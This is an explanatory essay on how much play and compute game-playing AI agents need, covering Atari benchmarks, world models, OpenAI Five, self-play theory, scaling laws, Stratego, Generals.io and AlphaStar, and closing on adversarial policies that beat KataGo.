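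Researchers have since adopted a test that allows only two hours of play in each of 26 games. The agent makes 100,000 decisions per game, one for every four frames. A score of 0 per cent represents random play, and 100 per cent represents the average human player. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), the people who set the human scores learned each game under the same limits, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

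| Agent | Play per game | Score, with human level at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 926 hours | median below 100% (57 games) |
| Rainbow, 2017 | 83 hours | median 100% (57 games) |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | 2 hours | median 116% (26 games) |
| DyMoDreamer, 2025 | 2 hours | median 71% (26 games) |
| BBF, 2026 re-run | 2 hours | interquartile mean 84% (26 games) |
| MeanQ-BBF, 2026 | 2 hours | interquartile mean 96% (26 games) |

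*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which searches ahead using a learned model of the game. It beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. DQN's median score on the same games was lower, at 96 per cent of the human level, even with 500 times as much play. But Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues point out in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) that EfficientZero also reset levels early to get more varied experience, which makes it hard to compare with agents that did not.

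The choice of average also affects the reported score. DyMoDreamer's mean score is 157 per cent, more than twice its median, because a few games that suit computers produce very high scores. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) uses the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest.

The drop from 83 hours to two overstates the progress, because the designers of the short test left out games that require advanced exploration or memory. Even among the games that remain, *Freeway* is hard to learn, because the player scores only by getting all the way across a road, and random play will almost certainly never do that within the limit. Four of the five rival agents listed in *DyMoDreamer* scored zero. DyMoDreamer scored only 6.4 points, against 30 for a human, even with a special exploration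 setting for this game.

The agent BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") gets more out of its experience by training on it more often. Like DQN, it stores its past play and trains on examples drawn from it. DQN adjusts its network once for every four decisions, whereas BBF performs best with eight adjustments per decision, 32 times as many. So much repetition would normally make a network memorise its small stock of examples, so BBF periodically resets some of its layers. It also learns to predict how its internal description of the game will change, which provides a label at every step, whether or not the agent scores.

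Feigenbaum and colleagues ran BBF with two adjustments per decision to save computation, so it could probably have scored higher than the 84 per cent in the table. They raised the score to 96 per cent by training five copies of the network and averaging their estimates, which took eight times the computing time. A single network about the same size as the five combined took 14 times as long and scored only 72 per cent. Two hours of play evidently do not provide enough information to train a much larger network well, at least when nothing else about the training changes.

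### Learning inside a predicted game

An agent's observations carry far more information than its rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it may go thousands of frames without scoring, but each new frame shows what its last action did. World models learn from this information by predicting the next frame. The actual frame then serves as the label, so no person has to supply one.

Hafner and colleagues' agent, DreamerV3, compresses each image into a short code and trains a world model to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game will end, given the agent's action. The policy then trains on sequences of about 16 steps that the world model generates, and a value network estimates the rewards beyond that point. When Hafner and colleagues stopped some labels from shaping the world model's internal codes, they found that performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the images,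 and less on predicting rewards and values. Larger versions of DreamerV3, up to 400 million weights, scored higher and needed less play, unlike the enlarged BBF.

Their hardest test was to find a diamond in *Minecraft*, a game of digging and building in a randomly generated world. The player has to obtain 12 items in order, including wood, stone and an iron pickaxe, and gets a reward only for each new item. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any human examples. That is 58 days of play at the game's 20 steps a second, and the training took nine days on one GPU. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, not counting the time they spent learning the game. The researchers also made blocks easier for the agent to break, because a policy that chooses at random struggles to hold a key down for long.

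The next version, Dreamer 4, learned only from recordings and did not play the real game until its final test. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of human play, with the video, the mouse and keyboard actions, and a record of events such as obtaining an item. They trained a world model on the recordings and an initial policy that imitated the players, then improved the policy by trial and error inside the world model.

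Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long test games. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of the games and a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent. An agent that adapted a ready-made vision and language model to imitate the same players made the iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Practice inside the world model helped most with the later items, which are the hardest to reach by imitation.

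This does not reduce the total amount of play. The recordings cover 106 days, almost twice as much as DreamerV3 needed, although the two tests had different controls and time limits. The difference lies in who played and when. A robot's owner might prefer to collect recordings from skilled operators rather than let an untrained policy control the machine.

A person playing inside the world model could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best rival model. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. When it was trained with recorded actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its predictions were nearly as accurate as when it had actions for every hour. Plain video is much easier to obtain than video with a record of every key press.

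### What people already know

People bring existing knowledge to a new game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. In its test game, the player collects a key and opens a door while avoiding spikes and angry pink slime. Most people can work out the goal at a glance. The researchers then made a version that was the same except that the objects' appearance gave no hint of what they did.

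Players of the altered version took 4.3 minutes on average, more than twice as long as players of the original. They died 11.1 times on average and passed through many more distinct states. They also took longer to reach the door after picking up the key, presumably because they no longer had a reason to connect the two.

An agent with random weights starts with no such expectations. It has to learn that a key is worth having by touching one, and that spikes are dangerous by dying on them. Even with the objects disguised, the human players in the experiment finished within minutes, which suggests that the familiar pictures were only part of their advantage. They still had their general experience of games, such as knowing that a screen contains separate objects and that they control one of them.

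The knowledge a person brings to a game explains part of the difference between their few minutes of play and Rainbow's 83 hours. The person spent years acquiring it, so counting only the minutes understates how much experience they needed. But those years also prepare the person for thousands of other tasks, whereas Rainbow's developers trained a new network for each game.

### Atari without a simulator

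Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, removed the simulator's advantages by having a robot play Atari games with a real joystick. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which costs less than $1,000 to build. A small computer runs the game on a five-inch screen. A camera films the screen, and a second computer chooses the actions and sends them to three motors that move the joystick and press its button.

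The game keeps running while the agent chooses and carries out an action. About 165 milliseconds pass between a signal appearing on the screen and the joystick moving, not counting the time a network needs to choose the action. At 60 frames a second, that is a delay of about ten frames. The agent receives its own recent actions as input along with the picture, because some of their effects have not yet appeared. The agent also cannot read the score from the game's memory, so the developers displayed each reward as a coded pattern beside the picture.

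Trial and error damaged the equipment. Screws worked loose, the motors' plastic gears wore out and a plastic fitting broke. The robot's movements were so jerky that they also wore out the joystick, a model that lasts for years when people use it. The team fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that briefly cuts a motor's power when its current rises too high.

The finished system learned six games, including *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, in runs of five and a half hours. Each game had four or five runs, and all six games together took about 145 hours, during which nobody had to step in. At this speed, Rainbow's 83 hours of play would take three and a half days per game, and the only way to collect experience faster is to build more robots.

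Using more robots brings another difficulty, because even robots of identical design differ slightly. After six hours of learning, Javed and colleagues moved the trained policies to a second robot of the same design, and the scores fell in all six games. In *Pong*, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball, because tiny differences in the motors and joystick had changed the timing. The team continued training on the second robot in two of the games, and the scores improved in both. Copies of a simulator are identical, so developers can pool experience from them without having to correct for such differences.

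### Comparing people and AI systems

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended the comparison from games to AI in general. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which holds at the upper end of that range; with 10 trillion tokens it is 50,000-fold. He adds that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if all 16 years of earlier life count as practice, the teenager has used a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their driving systems.

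One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining over billions of years. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than that, about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters needs only two bits. It cannot contain a finished network the size of a leading model. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that people learn the rest during their lives.

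This answer rules out an inherited copy of a trained brain, but not a large inherited head start. Go-Explore's score rose 40-fold after its developers specified a few features of the game, and that description took up almost no space. Patel also has a reply that does not depend on the size of the genome. If pretraining took the place of evolution, a pretrained model should learn new skills with as little teaching and practice as an educated adult needs. Yet developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for each skill, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a practice problem that a student would do once or twice.

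Another objection is that the figure of 200 million tokens leaves out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including sensory data would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. He doubts that sensory data should count for so much, because people who are blind or deaf from an early age are just as intelligent as everyone else. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole adds little, since a blind child still hears and handles things all day.

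Perhaps larger models would close the gap, since they learn more from each example. Patel answers this with a formula from a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, which estimates a language model's prediction error as

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, the term for model size is about 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large model would reduce the size term to zero. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the error, which would allow about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. The formula describes one family of networks and could fail for a different design, but it does suggest that size alone will not bring today's models to human efficiency.

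Patel does not conclude that the inefficiency makes AI uneconomic. A person who had to read every public code repository before writing a program would be unemployable, because all that study would produce only one worker. A trained model can run in any number of copies, so its developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. AlphaZero likewise had to play its 44 million games of chess only once for every later copy to benefit.

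The saving is greatest when all the copies face the same task, as they do in chess. Patel notes that some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and each may require new learning. Keen's second robot needed more training just to use another joystick of the same model.

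## The argument that enough compute masters any game people can play

A method that needs thousands of years of practice can still be useful if the practice requires only computing time. François Chollet said in a December 2019 interview with The Verge, *Why video games and board games aren’t a good measure of AI*, that a network can master any game if it is expressive enough and trained on a dense enough sample of play. He estimated that this would cost tens of millions of dollars for the strategy game Warcraft III. He did not think such a win would be a sign of intelligence, or that it would teach him anything except how to scale up deep learning.

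OpenAI's researchers drew a more hopeful conclusion. In 2018 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told PCGamesInsider.biz that if people can simulate a problem at a large enough scale, "there's no barrier to what you can do with this". He agreed with Chollet about games but disagreed about what mastering one was good for.

### The premises

Both statements rest on the same argument, which has five premises:

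- **Simulation:** Software can run the game, cheaply enough to play it as often as training requires.
- **Scoring:** A program can compute the result.
- **Coverage:** Training can include the situations that matter against skilled opponents, or situations similar enough to them.
- **Fit:** A large enough network can represent a policy better than any human's, and training can find that policy.
- **Scale:** More compute buys more play and larger networks, which keep making the agent stronger until it overtakes people.

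The claim about labels is that a game can be both simulated and scored, but some games allow only one of these. Football has an exact score, but software can only approximate the players' bodies. A storytelling contest is easy to run on a computer, though no rule determines which story is best.

The argument needs the coverage premise because a label is useful only if it belongs to a situation the agent has to handle. Every game that OpenAI's one-on-one Dota agent trained on had a result, but the agent still lost to an opponent who bought a magic wand early. The fit premise makes two separate claims, that the network can represent a good policy and that training will find it. A network with enough weights can represent almost any policy, but training adjusts the weights in small steps and may settle on a mediocre one.

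The scale premise is the hardest to test because its truth depends on what counts as enough compute. With unlimited compute, Shannon's search through 10¹²⁰ lines of play would find perfect moves in chess without any learning. The claim is interesting only if "enough" means an amount that somebody could pay for. Even then, its defenders can blame any failure on too small a budget. Their case is much stronger if an agent's strength rises predictably with compute, because researchers can then estimate the cost in advance.

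### Which games the claim covers

Taken literally, "any game people can play" includes games that test nearly everything people can do. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In an easy version, a chatbot passes if it fools a third of its judges in a short chat. A program might need most of the knowledge and conversational ability of an educated adult to fool expert judges with no time limit. If the claim covers this game, it implies that enough compute will produce human-level general intelligence, which is far more than winning at Go has shown.

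The imitation game also does not meet the premises about simulation and scoring. The judge is part of the environment and decides the result, so a simulator would have to contain a convincing model of a person. More compute would not help until somebody had built such a model.

Defenders of the claim can limit it to popular competitive games, such as those with cash prizes of more than $1,000. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, partly because tournaments need exact rules and an undisputed winner, which make a game easier to simulate and score. But tennis also has cash prizes, so the claim must also be limited to games that people play with boards, cards or computers.

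The argument also has to leave out games designed to defeat the method. Suppose the game with 40 two-way choices began with a riddle that revealed the correct sequence. A person could solve the riddle and win on the first attempt. An agent that starts with random weights cannot read, so it would still need about a trillion attempts. A language model might solve the riddle, but it would have learned to read from text rather than from playing the game.

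Some games are too simple for a program to outplay careful people. Two careful people always draw at noughts and crosses, so a program can do no better than draw against them. That still leaves a large class of games that have exact rules and a definite result, that software can run, and at which the best humans still make mistakes.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI ran the largest test of the argument with Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team. OpenAI (2018) announced that its program, OpenAI Five, had begun to beat amateur teams. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the program acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

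*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version. Its network has 159 million weights, most of them in a layer that carries memory from one step to the next. A copy of the network controls each of the five heroes. At each step, the network receives about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of every visible unit, and chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. The game supplies these numbers directly because drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed.

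OpenAI Five started with random weights and used no human games and no search. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy. It played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

People still put a good deal of knowledge into the training. The reward counted kills, deaths and collected resources as well as victories, and subtracted the other team's reward. When OpenAI rewarded an earlier one-on-one agent for wins alone, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached only semi-professional strength. Handwritten scripts chose the order in which OpenAI Five's heroes bought items. The developers also varied the heroes' health and speed at random during training, because an early one-on-one agent had beaten other programs but faltered against people.

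The result surprised specialists, including OpenAI's own team, which had expected that games with such distant rewards would require a new kind of algorithm. Instead, the team gave a standard method far more compute and raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that a reward lost half its weight after five minutes instead of 46 seconds. Irpan, who had thought that hardware and software contributed about equally to AI's abilities, revised the split to 60–40 in favour of hardware after OpenAI's announcement.

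The main training run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total was about 7 × 10²² operations. Brockman said the program had played for 45,000 years, according to Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch*. He had estimated that a person needs up to 20,000 hours to reach professional level, so the program practised nearly 20,000 times as long.

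OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams, paiN Gaming and Big God, in 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. Both sides could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and could not use a few items that let one player control several units.

OpenAI then opened the program to the public for a long weekend to find out whether any strategies could exploit it. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 per cent. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play had begun. Excluding those games, it won 99.0 per cent.

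Only 29 of the 3,193 teams won a game. The first was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* credits the run of ten to "split-pushing", which means attacking in several places at once instead of fighting one large battle. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so a team that found a winning plan could repeat it.

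Chollet said that within days, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat OpenAI Five. A handful of teams did, but more than 99 per cent never won. Still, split-pushing is a normal tactic, and 45,000 years of self-play had not prepared the agent for a team that used it well. OpenAI had called the program a step towards systems that can handle "the complexity and uncertainty of the real world". Chollet replied that it could not handle the complexity of Dota 2, because it had learned only a small part of the hero pool. OpenAI Five mastered a restricted version of the game but had at least one serious weakness.

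After the match with OG, the OpenAI Five team trained a new agent from scratch with the final code and the final version of the game. Berner and colleagues report that training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original compute, and that the new agent won more than 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. The extra compute had gone into a run in which the developers changed the code, the network and the rules more than 20 times, and they could do without it only once they had learned what worked.

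At least for this method, compute helped mainly by supplying new games rather than by allowing more training on old ones. In small experiments early in training, using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times might prevent the agent from ever becoming competent. Processing eight times as much new experience in each update made learning about 2.5 times faster.

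Berner and colleagues ended by hypothesizing that their methods could solve "any zero-sum two-team continuous environment" that developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of at once. This claim is narrower than Brockman's remark of the year before, and its restriction to zero-sum environments with two teams is important.

### Why self-play suits two-player zero-sum games

A self-taught agent has to face people who may play quite differently from its training opponents. In two-player zero-sum games, there is a mathematical reason to think it can cope.

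Rock-paper-scissors can be scored with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A player who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 points a round to someone who always throws paper. A player who throws each a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. If both players do this, they are at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

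John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v such that

v = max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

Here x and y are the two players' strategies, which may involve chance, and u is the first player's average result. The middle expression is the best result the first player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. The right one is the lowest result the second player can hold the first to. Because they are equal, a player with an equilibrium strategy gets at least v against any opponent. In a game that treats both players alike, v is zero, so the player never loses on average. An agent that reached equilibrium by self-play would need no experience of human opponents.

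Self-play does not always lead to mastery. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new agent learns only to beat the previous one, the agents will switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Larger games with hidden information can produce similar cycles. For example, bluffing works while opponents rarely call, but they then learn to call more often until it stops working.

Researchers have several ways to stop the cycling. Fictitious play trains against the average of all earlier strategies. A more recent method, magnetic mirror descent, penalises a policy for changing too much in one update and for becoming too predictable. Matej Straka, who built a program for the online strategy game Generals.io, writes in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that mathematicians have proved this method converges to a quantal-response equilibrium in two-player zero-sum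 games. In such an equilibrium, players favour better moves but sometimes choose worse ones. Straka argues that PPO limits its updates in nearly the same way, which would explain why PPO works well in practice.

Proofs of this kind usually assume that the learner can adjust its policy for one situation without affecting others, and that it has an accurate value for each option. A neural network meets neither condition. It uses the same weights in every situation, estimates values from a limited number of games, and never encounters most of the positions in a game like Go. The proofs give developers a good reason to try self-play, but they do not guarantee that a network will find an equilibrium.

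Even a true equilibrium strategy does not guarantee mastery. In rock-paper-scissors, a player using one only breaks even against an opponent who always throws rock. In chess or Dota 2, however, people make errors that lose games even to an opponent who is not trying to exploit them, so a near-equilibrium strategy can win often.

The guarantee also no longer holds when players can gain from cooperating. Two self-taught drivers might learn to keep to the left, which works until they meet people who keep to the right. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) makes this point about communication, where self-play without human data may not produce a policy that works well with humans. OpenAI Five's games had ten heroes, but one policy controlled each side and its heroes shared nearly all their information, so each match was close to a two-player game.

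### How strength rises with compute

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured how playing strength changes with additional compute. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five marbles in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Their networks ranged from 4 to 256 units per layer. They trained each configuration six times and used matches between agents to establish Elo ratings for more than 2,000 agents in total.

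The Elo system predicts that a player with rating r₁ will score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

on average against a player with rating r₂, counting a draw as half a win. For the best network size at each budget, the ratings rose by about 220 points whenever the training compute increased tenfold. That allows the formula to be written in terms of the two players' compute, C₁ and C₂:

E = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

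The exponent α is the number of rating points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. It was 0.55 in both games, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute should score 1/(1 + 0.5^0.55), or about 59 per cent.

The slope is steeper for the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Andy Jones trained AlphaZero agents in 2021 on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from his results. They don't know why it is higher, though Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros only widened theirs.

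| Compute advantage | Expected score, Connect Four and Pentago | Expected score, Hex |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 59% | 71% |
| 10 times | 78% | 95% |
| 100 times | 93% | 99.7% |

Jones's own rule of thumb was that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. With any of these exponents, each equal gain in rating requires multiplying the compute by the same factor again. A Connect Four agent needs about 54 times its opponent's compute to score 90 per cent, and a Hex agent needs about five times.

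Brockman remembered the Dota project in similar terms on the podcast Cheeky Pint. The team began with 16 processor cores, and nearly every week he found that they had doubled the number of cores and that performance had doubled too. He kept wondering when the improvement would stop, and "it just never did". OpenAI stopped training its second agent while it was still improving, so the Dota results do not show where the limit is.

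In the smaller games, researchers can tell how close agents are to the limit of perfect play. In Connect Four, the ratings followed the same trend until the largest agents were within ten points of a program that plays perfectly, and then levelled off. In Pentago, they levelled off near the strength of an almost perfect opponent, which used a four-terabyte database of solved positions for the first part of the game. More compute brought the agents close to perfect play in both games. This is the clearest support for the scale premise, though only for games that conventional programs can also play perfectly or nearly so.

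Larger networks also reached a higher rating from the same number of training positions, so using compute for a larger network can reduce the play required. Neumann and Gros estimate that AlphaZero might have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to 100 times larger, if their law also holds for Go and chess. They warn that it might not, since those games are much larger and AlphaZero used a different kind of network.

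### Stratego and Generals.io

Chollet's estimate of tens of millions of dollars for Warcraft III was reasonable in 2019, but programs have since mastered some difficult games for far less. In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego site. DeepNash still fell short of the best humans, despite years of work by dozens of people and millions of dollars of computation.

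*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat the best human player and cost a few thousand dollars to train. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

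Hidden information makes Stratego hard to learn because the value of a move depends on what the player would have done with other pieces. Marching an unknown piece towards the enemy is a good bluff only if the player also does it with strong pieces. Each change to the policy alters the value of other moves, so training can cycle through the same strategies without improving. Sokota and colleagues therefore made large updates early in training, with a strong penalty that kept the policy varied, and reduced both as the agent improved. If the penalty fell too fast, the agent improved quickly at first but then became predictable and stopped learning.

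A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces by training on self-play games, in which the pieces' true identities are recorded. During a match, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from this network, simulates each candidate move against them, and adjusts its policy towards the moves with the best results. This takes a little over a second per move.

The main training run took 16 GPUs a week and 163 million games. The researchers estimate that this was a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash had played, and about one five-hundredth of the compute. How much compute is enough evidently depends on the algorithm and the simulator. DeepNash's developers might have succeeded with much more compute, but better methods turned out to need far less.

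In Generals.io, each player spreads an army over a grid, seeing only the squares next to its own territory, and tries to capture the square where the opponent started. Straka's first agent, from 2025, began by imitating 16,320 human games, then played against a small pool of its earlier versions, earning extra reward for gaining land and armies. Without that extra reward, it learned to attack constantly, which beat many people but not those who knew how to defend. Straka's agent finished among the top 25 players.

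Straka concluded that these aids were compensating for a slow simulator, which produced about 3,500 steps a second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a new simulator that runs entirely on a GPU and produces 42.8 million steps a second. The second agent trained without human games or extra rewards, playing only against its current version. After a week of training on four GPUs, it came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. It beat the best human player by 189 games to 67 and the second best by 32 to 18.

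The agent needed some help to get started, because a random player on a full-size board almost never captures the opponent's base and so gets hardly any reward to learn from. The developers began with the two bases only two to six squares apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. They also gave it a handmade memory of things such as where it had last seen enemy armies. In a separate test, extra rewards for material still gave an advantage of 150 Elo points after one day of training and 90 after two. A faster simulator replaced a good deal of the human knowledge needed, but not all of it.

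Not every recent success is evidence for deep reinforcement learning in particular. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, the program Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents the win mainly as an advance in search.

### Whether data needs grow combinatorially

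Chollet qualified his claim, warning in The Verge that the amount of data a deep learning model needs is "a combinatorial function of task complexity", so even slightly complex tasks can require an impractical amount of it. If he is right, the premises about coverage and scale will both fail as games become more complicated.

The number of possible situations does grow in this way. Each cell of a Hex board is empty or holds a stone of one of two colours, so a board with n cells on each side has at most 3^(n²) arrangements. That is 19,683 for Jones's smallest board, 3 × 3, and about 4 × 10³⁸ for the largest, 9 × 9. If compute had to rise in the same proportion, the largest board would have needed about 10³⁴ times as much as the smallest, which no computer could provide. Yet Jones's agents became steadily stronger with compute on every board size.

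Pentago supports the same conclusion. It offers up to 288 moves per turn and Connect Four at most seven, but additional compute brought the same proportional advantage in both. Ataraxos played 163 million games of Stratego, a negligible number compared with the game's 10³³ arrangements. These agents' networks applied what they had learned in one position to similar ones, and in board games that was enough to beat the best humans without literally sampling the games densely.

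This works only if similar situations call for similar play, and Dota 2's heroes are a harder case because each has its own abilities. There are about 2.5 million ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes, and about 11 quadrillion from all 117. If OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play consisted of 45-minute games, it played about 500 million of them, or roughly 200 for each pair of teams from the 17 heroes. The same number of games with all 117 heroes would have covered only about one pair in 20 million.

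A network could still learn much of what it needs about a hero from games with other teams, so the training required need not rise anywhere near 20 millionfold. OpenAI Five's matches against people do not show how much more play the full pool would have required. Chollet was right that the situations multiply, but the Hex and Stratego results contradict his assumption that the data must multiply at the same rate.

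## Games that test the argument

Hex, Connect Four and Stratego suit the argument well because software can simulate them with little computation, the rules determine the result, and the two players have opposite interests. Other games fit its premises less well, either because they need more computation or better training opponents, or because they involve people in ways that no simulator reproduces well.

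### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings, all in real time. Each plays one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. Players see only the areas near their own forces, so they have to send units to scout what the opponent is building.

StarCraft II is a hard case for the coverage premise because every strategy beats some others and loses to some. DeepMind (2019) compared the game to rock-paper-scissors for this reason that January, when it presented an early version of its program AlphaStar. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), published that October, describes the final version. An agent has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns who won. DeepMind thought an agent without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of finding a successful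 strategy, so it first trained a network to imitate people, using about 971,000 recorded games. The resulting policy played better than 84 per cent of active players, and later training kept steering it towards human strategies.

Ordinary self-play then ran into cycles, and training against a mixture of all past versions did not produce strong agents either. DeepMind instead trained a league with two kinds of agent. Main agents were trained to beat all the others, while exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in other agents so that those agents could learn to fix them.

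The league also chose opponents by difficulty. In one version of the rule, the chance of meeting an opponent was proportional to (1 − w)², where w is the agent's win rate against it. An opponent the agent beats nine times in ten gets a weight of 0.01, and one it beats half the time gets 0.25, so the agent meets the harder opponent 25 times as often. A strategy that still often beats the agent therefore stays in its training games even if most of the league no longer uses it.

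DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, using 32 TPU chips for each agent. The final version reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the official server. It had to move a camera to see different parts of the map and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. A professional player approved these limits.

The later limits on AlphaStar's view and speed were a response to a complaint about an earlier version, which had beaten the professional MaNa five games to none in December 2018. That version could see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from its units. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, also found that it had a large advantage in speed. In one game AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa 270, but MaNa's fastest bursts were mostly switching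 between groups of units, while AlphaStar's came in battles. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions a minute or more for five seconds, while professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. MaNa won a further game in January 2019, when AlphaStar had to use a camera, although that version had trained for only half as long.

The LessWrong contributor orthonormal wrote in an essay also titled *AlphaStar* (2019) that even the final version carried out a few solid plans with superb control but barely reacted to what the other player was doing. In one game, a version from the middle of training trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran factories can lift off and move, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead, then started rebuilding it before the units could get out.

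Orthonormal traced part of the weakness to the league. Playing Zerg well requires scouting and adapting, which the Zerg agents had not learned to do, so they relied on early attacks that are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. The Terran and Protoss agents therefore never practised against a Zerg player who builds up for a long game, and they did worse against people who played that way. In Orthonormal's view, AlphaStar could not reason "if I do this, they will do that, so I should do something else". It could only acquire good responses as the league eliminated agents that lacked them, which would take an impractical amount of computation in a game with so many possible plans.

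But causal reasoning is a kind of computation, so training could in principle find a network that performs it. AlphaGo Zero's network played strongly without searching ahead, even in positions it had never encountered, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised responses. Orthonormal accepted that training could produce an agent that acts as if it had reasoned causally, so the disagreement is mainly about how much training this would take. The Zerg problem does not settle the disagreement, because agents that rarely play long games get little reward for learning to plan for them, whatever their networks could represent.

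Shortly after the essay appeared, a newer AlphaStar won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, who was not using his own equipment. It lost the other because it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack after Serral had assembled a late-game army. Another player at the same event beat it seven games to three. *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, a later analysis of AlphaStar's code and recorded games, also lists scouting and reasoning among its weaknesses. David Silver, who led the research, had said DeepMind "may rest at this point" rather than pursue the very best players, so it is uncertain whether a larger league would have fixed these weaknesses.

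### Opponents that exploit Go programs

Go meets the simulation and scoring premises exactly, and its best programs far surpass human players in ordinary games. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained opponent that amateurs can beat but that won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move in those games, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans.

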